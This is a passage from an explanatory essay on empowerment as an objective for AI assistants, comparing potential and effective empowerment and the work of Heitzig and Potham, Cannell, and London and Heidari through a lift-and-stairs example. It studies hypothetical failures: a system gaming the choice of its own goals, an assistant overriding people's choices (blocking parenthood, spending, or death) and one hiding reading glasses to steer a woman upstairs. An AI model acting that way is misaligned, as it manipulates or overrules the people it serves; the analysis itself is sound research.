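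With everything else fixed, the assistant's best choice depends on how often it assumes the woman would want to use the studio if she could climb. If it assumes 5% of days, the probability that she can't climb is 74%, the lift is worth 0.31 bits on average, and the assistant should install it. If it assumes 1% of days, the probability is 55%, the lift is worth only 0.23 bits, and the assistant should repair the door instead.

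A more careful assistant would treat her interest as uncertain too, but then it would learn something about her goals. In the earlier example of such an assistant, 20 days without a visit practically ruled out her being both able to climb and keen to paint. So the assistant believed that if she could climb, she had no interest in the studio. The calculation that estimates her ability also produces this belief, even if the assistant never uses it.

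This objection applies only when the assistant estimates the woman's ability from her choices, and the assistant often has better evidence. For example, a wheelchair user can't roll up an ordinary flight of stairs, whatever her reason for going up. The assistant can also learn from the woman's attempts at the stairs without knowing why she wanted to go up.

Even when the assistant has only her choices to go on, it may need to know much less about her wants than goal inference would require. Suppose it has watched for so long that any able woman with the slightest interest would have gone up by now. Starting from even odds, the probability that she can't climb is

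$$P(\text{unable}) = \frac{1}{1+u},$$

where $u$ is the share of able women who would never use a studio. If $u$ is anywhere between 10% and 50%, this probability is between 91% and 67%, and the lift is worth between 0.38 and 0.28 bits. The lift beats the door throughout this range, so one rough figure about women in general is enough. A reward function would have to specify how much this particular woman values the studio compared with every other room. But if repairing the door added 0.3 bits, the assistant would need a more precise figure for $u$.

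### Following a person's lead

Some assistants pick up information about goals without being designed to. The copilot in the Lunar Lander study wasn't given the flags' location, but it received the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that an assistant that sees someone's recent actions will implicitly infer her goal. They added that the assistant doesn't choose from an explicit list of candidate goals and may learn only a rough summary of her intentions.

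Their defence is partly convincing. In the grid experiment, goal inference failed because the list of candidate goals was wrong, and an assistant without a list can't fail in quite that way. But the copilot also earned a reward when the craft landed, which Du and colleagues considered necessary because empowerment alone can lead to failed assistance. The designers had therefore already built in the assumption that players wanted to land, and only the landing place was left to infer.

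Effective empowerment depends on goals more directly, because it measures a person's influence under her actual behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says the features that ESR learns encode "which states the human may want to reach given their current action". In one of the simulated kitchens, the assistant waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. A person who did this would have worked out which pot the cook was trying to fill. ESR has no separate estimate of the cook's goal, but its predictions of where her actions lead provide much of the same information.

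Predictable text also contains clues to goals. Suppose a programmer names a function `sort_by_date`. A language model can predict some of the code that follows because the name shows what she is trying to do. It would predict different code after `sort_by_price`. Ellis and colleagues' assistant can therefore work without a separate model of her goal, but its suggestions still depend on evidence about it.

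### Deciding which outcomes count

Potential empowerment doesn't depend on the woman's present behaviour, but a designer still has to decide which outcomes to treat as different. The calculations so far have treated each room as one outcome. If a designer instead counts four things the woman could do in the studio, such as painting and sewing, as separate outcomes, the lift raises the number of outcomes she can reach from three to seven, a gain of $\log_2(7/3) \approx 1.22$ bits. If another designer counts ten dishes she could cook in the kitchen as separate outcomes and the studio as a single outcome, the lift raises the number from 12 to 13, a gain of only 0.12 bits.

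Recording every detail wouldn't avoid the choice. The position of each teaspoon would then count as an outcome, and an assistant could raise her empowerment more by giving her extra teaspoons than by giving her access to a room. A designer who leaves out the teaspoons is judging what people care about.

Heitzig and Potham make this judgement explicit by starting from a set of possible goals. In their 2026 version, every state of the world must satisfy at least one possible goal, and all goals count equally. They suggest deriving the set from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so the robot needs no data about a particular person's goals. This is less intrusive than studying what the woman wants, but it still uses information about what people want.

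Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also mention a companion manuscript on how a system that maximizes goal attainment can game the choice of its own goals. For example, a system that could edit its list of goals might add a separate one for sitting on each kitchen chair. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

Heitzig and Potham claim only that the robot forms no beliefs about people's *actual* goals. This is accurate when the robot scores someone's power, because the score doesn't depend on how likely she is to have each goal. But to plan ahead, the robot has to predict what she will do, which depends on her goals. In their 2025 version, the robot averages over possible goals, drawing new ones at each step. If it thought the woman could climb, it would predict frequent trips to the studio, although she has never made one. If each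 climb carried a small risk of a bad fall, the robot would overestimate her danger.

This could matter more when a person is at risk of harming herself. In their analysis, the robot gives her the means to do so only if it predicts she very probably won't. A prediction based on average goals could be badly wrong about a person in despair.

People can also tell the robot what they want. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot has a reason to commit itself to obeying commands or labelled buttons, because someone who knows what each button does can reach more of her possible goals. The woman could press "studio" and the robot would carry her up without having to guess that she wanted to go. This works well for people who ask for things, but a woman who gave up on the studio years ago may never press the button. Heitzig and Potham call it a "working hypothesis" that a completely goal-agnostic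 approach is enough to make AI systems safe and useful.

Maximizing empowerment also requires someone to decide whose options count. Yang and colleagues showed that maximizing one person's empowerment can reduce another's, which matters in homes with caregivers or relatives. If the woman's husband carries a cello upstairs every day, a lift that let her reach the studio might leave too little room for him. Yang and colleagues developed versions of empowerment that let an assistant help one person without harming another. As *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes, earlier work had mostly considered a single assistant with a single simulated user, or had treated everyone else as an adversary.

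### Two mistakes about the studio

Suppose the woman can't climb the stairs and would love to paint. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment, but wrongly assumes that she can climb, counts the upstairs room as one she can already reach. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment ignores the room, even though she could reach it with help. Both assistants leave her downstairs, but they need different information to correct their mistakes.

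| | Potential empowerment, assuming she can climb | Effective empowerment, 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a lift | 2 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Score once the assistant learns that she can't climb | 1.58 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Gain from the lift after learning this | 0.42 bits | Depends on how she would use it |
| What the assistant needs to know | What she can do | What she would do with a lift |

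A failed attempt or a clinician's test would correct the estimate of potential empowerment but wouldn't change the estimate of effective empowerment. To decide whether to install a lift, the assistant would have to predict her behaviour afterwards. In the earlier examples, the lift raised her effective empowerment by about 0.4 bits if she spent 20% of her time painting, and lowered it by about 0.9 bits if she spent 90%. If she never went up, the gain would be zero. The assistant can't choose between these predictions without estimating how much she wants to paint.

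Measures of potential empowerment generally risk overestimating what people can do. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation of channel capacity treats that money as already theirs, although nobody could feasibly work out what to type. Cannell proposes counting only the actions a person could realistically compute, which again requires a model of that person's abilities.

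Maximizing potential empowerment can also produce unwanted help. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that the woman can't climb. The lift then adds about 0.02 bits on average, and the four-room calculation includes no offsetting loss, because a narrower staircase doesn't reduce the number of rooms she can reach. The assistant would therefore install the lift. But in the earlier probe example, a lift was worth 10 to an unable woman who used it and −6 to an uninterested one, and with those figures the expected value is $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 6 = -5.2$.

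Neglect may be harder to notice than unwanted help. A woman who squeezes past an unwanted lift every day can complain about it, but one who needs a lift and doesn't get it goes on living downstairs, and the assistant sees nothing unusual.

### When people want fewer options

An assistant that maximized someone's empowerment might still work against her even if it knew exactly what she could do, because people often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer holiday destinations to choose from. They don't want assistants to obstruct such a decision. Suppose a couple can choose from 16 destinations now but only four with a baby. An assistant that counted only destinations would treat the baby as a loss of 2 bits of empowerment and have a reason to make parenthood harder.

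A designer could add outcomes that only parents can reach, such as teaching a daughter to swim. If the designer added enough of them, having a child would increase the couple's empowerment, but the assistant would then have a reason to push childless couples into parenthood. Counting options can't determine which life is better for a particular couple.

Cannell defends empowerment by taking a much longer view. He argues that people with very different ambitions need many of the same things first, such as health, knowledge and money. An AI system could provide these without a detailed model of anyone's values. He expressed the idea roughly as

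$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\!\left(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\!\left(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\right).$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much a person values it, and $P$ is how much power she has in it. $\beta$ is the weight on each period relative to the one before, and $f$ turns a score into a plan. The claim is that as $\beta$ approaches 1, and the distant future counts almost as much as the present, a plan that maximizes her power becomes nearly the same as one that maximizes what she values. Cannell accepted that this fails for some values.

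He cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a simulated assistant tried to increase another agent's choices without knowing what the agent was rewarded for. When the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel, because the agent would have had fewer options inside. When it planned further ahead, it stepped aside and let the agent reach a large reward at the end of the maze.

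Commenters on his essay replied that power is useful only if people eventually spend it. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI system which only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, and would prefer to change him into someone who wanted power for its own sake. Patience can lead to hoarding. Suppose the woman's savings grow by 5% a year and her enjoyment is proportional to what she spends. If $\beta$ is 0.99, waiting another year multiplies the value of her savings by $1.05 \times 0.99 \approx 1.04$. Waiting is always better than spending, so an assistant that followed this rule would never let her buy paint.

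Cannell accepted much of this, agreeing that a system maximizing only empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of a short-term pleasure such as an expensive meal. He therefore proposed using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This still requires inferring goals, though short-term goals may well be easier to infer than lifelong ones.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could choose the right boundary between short and long term. If the boundary is too near, the system may behave like the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing. If it is too far, the system may never let people spend anything. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that a real pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing safely.

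That answer works well for pilots but less well for the commenter's example of tourists who pay for a submarine trip. Cannell suggested that they are trading money for social standing, since the trip gives them a good story to tell. An assistant would then have to know how much money a good story is worth, which depends on what the tourist values.

The sharpest disagreement was about people who want to give up all their power. A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the system would do if she wanted to die after living for 500 years. Cannell accepted that a system maximizing only her empowerment would never favour her death. He thought a well-designed system should prevent suicide anyway, because nearly everyone would prefer relief from suffering if they could have it. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. They disagreed about what a person may reasonably choose,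 and measuring her options can't resolve that.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis partly answers the charge of hoarding. Their robot asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible, since delay keeps the decision open and gives the person a chance to correct a mistake. In a simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys, because a choice that the robot would never carry out isn't really available to the person. By the same reasoning, a couple don't have the option of raising a child if their assistant will always stop them. A robot that scores people by the goals they can attain therefore has some reason to let them make irreversible choices, although it may still prefer that they wait.

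### Judging which options matter

An alternative is to state openly which options matter and why, as London and Heidari do in their account of assistance based on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach. They call an improvement *weakly beneficial* if it only lets someone do something new that she mildly prefers. A *meaningful* benefit must either improve her access to basic capabilities, such as bodily health, or help her pursue her considered life plan.

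In this framework, an assistant needs to know a person's goals to give some kinds of help but not others. The bathroom case below assumes that the woman has no other bathroom and can't climb the stairs. Each figure in bits comes from counting one outcome per room or per lamp colour.

| Help for a woman who can't climb | Added empowerment | Benefit in London and Heidari's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lift to her only bathroom | 0.42 bits | Meaningful, because she needs it for her health |
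| Lift to the studio, if painting is central to her life | 0.42 bits | Meaningful |
| Lift to the studio, if she has no interest in it | 0.42 bits | Weak at most |
| Lamp with eight colours | 3 bits | Weak, unless coloured light matters to her plans |

London and Heidari also set two minimum conditions for treating people acceptably. An AI system must not take away a person's last way of living that meets every basic threshold. It must also leave her able to live at least as well, by her own standards, as in any of her best available lives. If $Q$ is the set of lives open to her, her best lives are

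$$M(Q,v) = \{\,b \in Q : \text{no } b' \in Q \text{ has } v(b') \succ v(b)\,\}.$$

Here $v(b)$ rates the life $b$ on each of her goals separately, and $v(b') \succ v(b)$ means that $b'$ is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Suppose the woman cares about painting and friendship, and three lives score (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) on these goals. The life scoring (1, 1) is ruled out because (3, 1) is better for painting and no worse for friendship. The other two remain, and the assistant has no authority to choose between them.

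Under this condition, if a life with a child is among the best lives for the couple, an assistant that prevents them from having one acts wrongly, however many holiday destinations it preserves. But to apply the condition, the assistant must know what the couple value. London and Heidari also distinguish a person's considered values from her passing desires, so the assistant would need to know more about her than inverse reinforcement learning is usually used to infer.

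They allow an assistant to override someone's choice only under strict conditions. It must know what she would choose if she were well informed, she must be unaware of a relevant fact, there must be no way to tell her in time, and the intervention must not leave her worse off than the mistake would. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards a downtown train when he means to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. An assistant that hid the woman's reading glasses in the studio to get her to climb would not meet these conditions. Even if she wrongly believed she couldn't manage the stairs, the assistant would have plenty of time to tell her.

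Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires an AI system to understand a great deal about meaning and values, and that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. London and Heidari agree that putting their model into software would face serious obstacles. They don't currently intend it for that use, and offer it as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They also treat a person's values as fixed, which leaves out adaptive preferences. If the woman stopped caring about painting because she couldn't reach the studio, her present values would make the lift look like a weak benefit.

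London and Heidari's account also depends on knowing what people are able to do. They say that if a woman chooses long hours because she finds her job fulfilling, respect for her life plan counts against forcing her to take time off. If another woman works the same hours but has no real freedom to rest, her situation is a wrong that others should put right. An assistant that saw only their hours couldn't tell which of them needed help.
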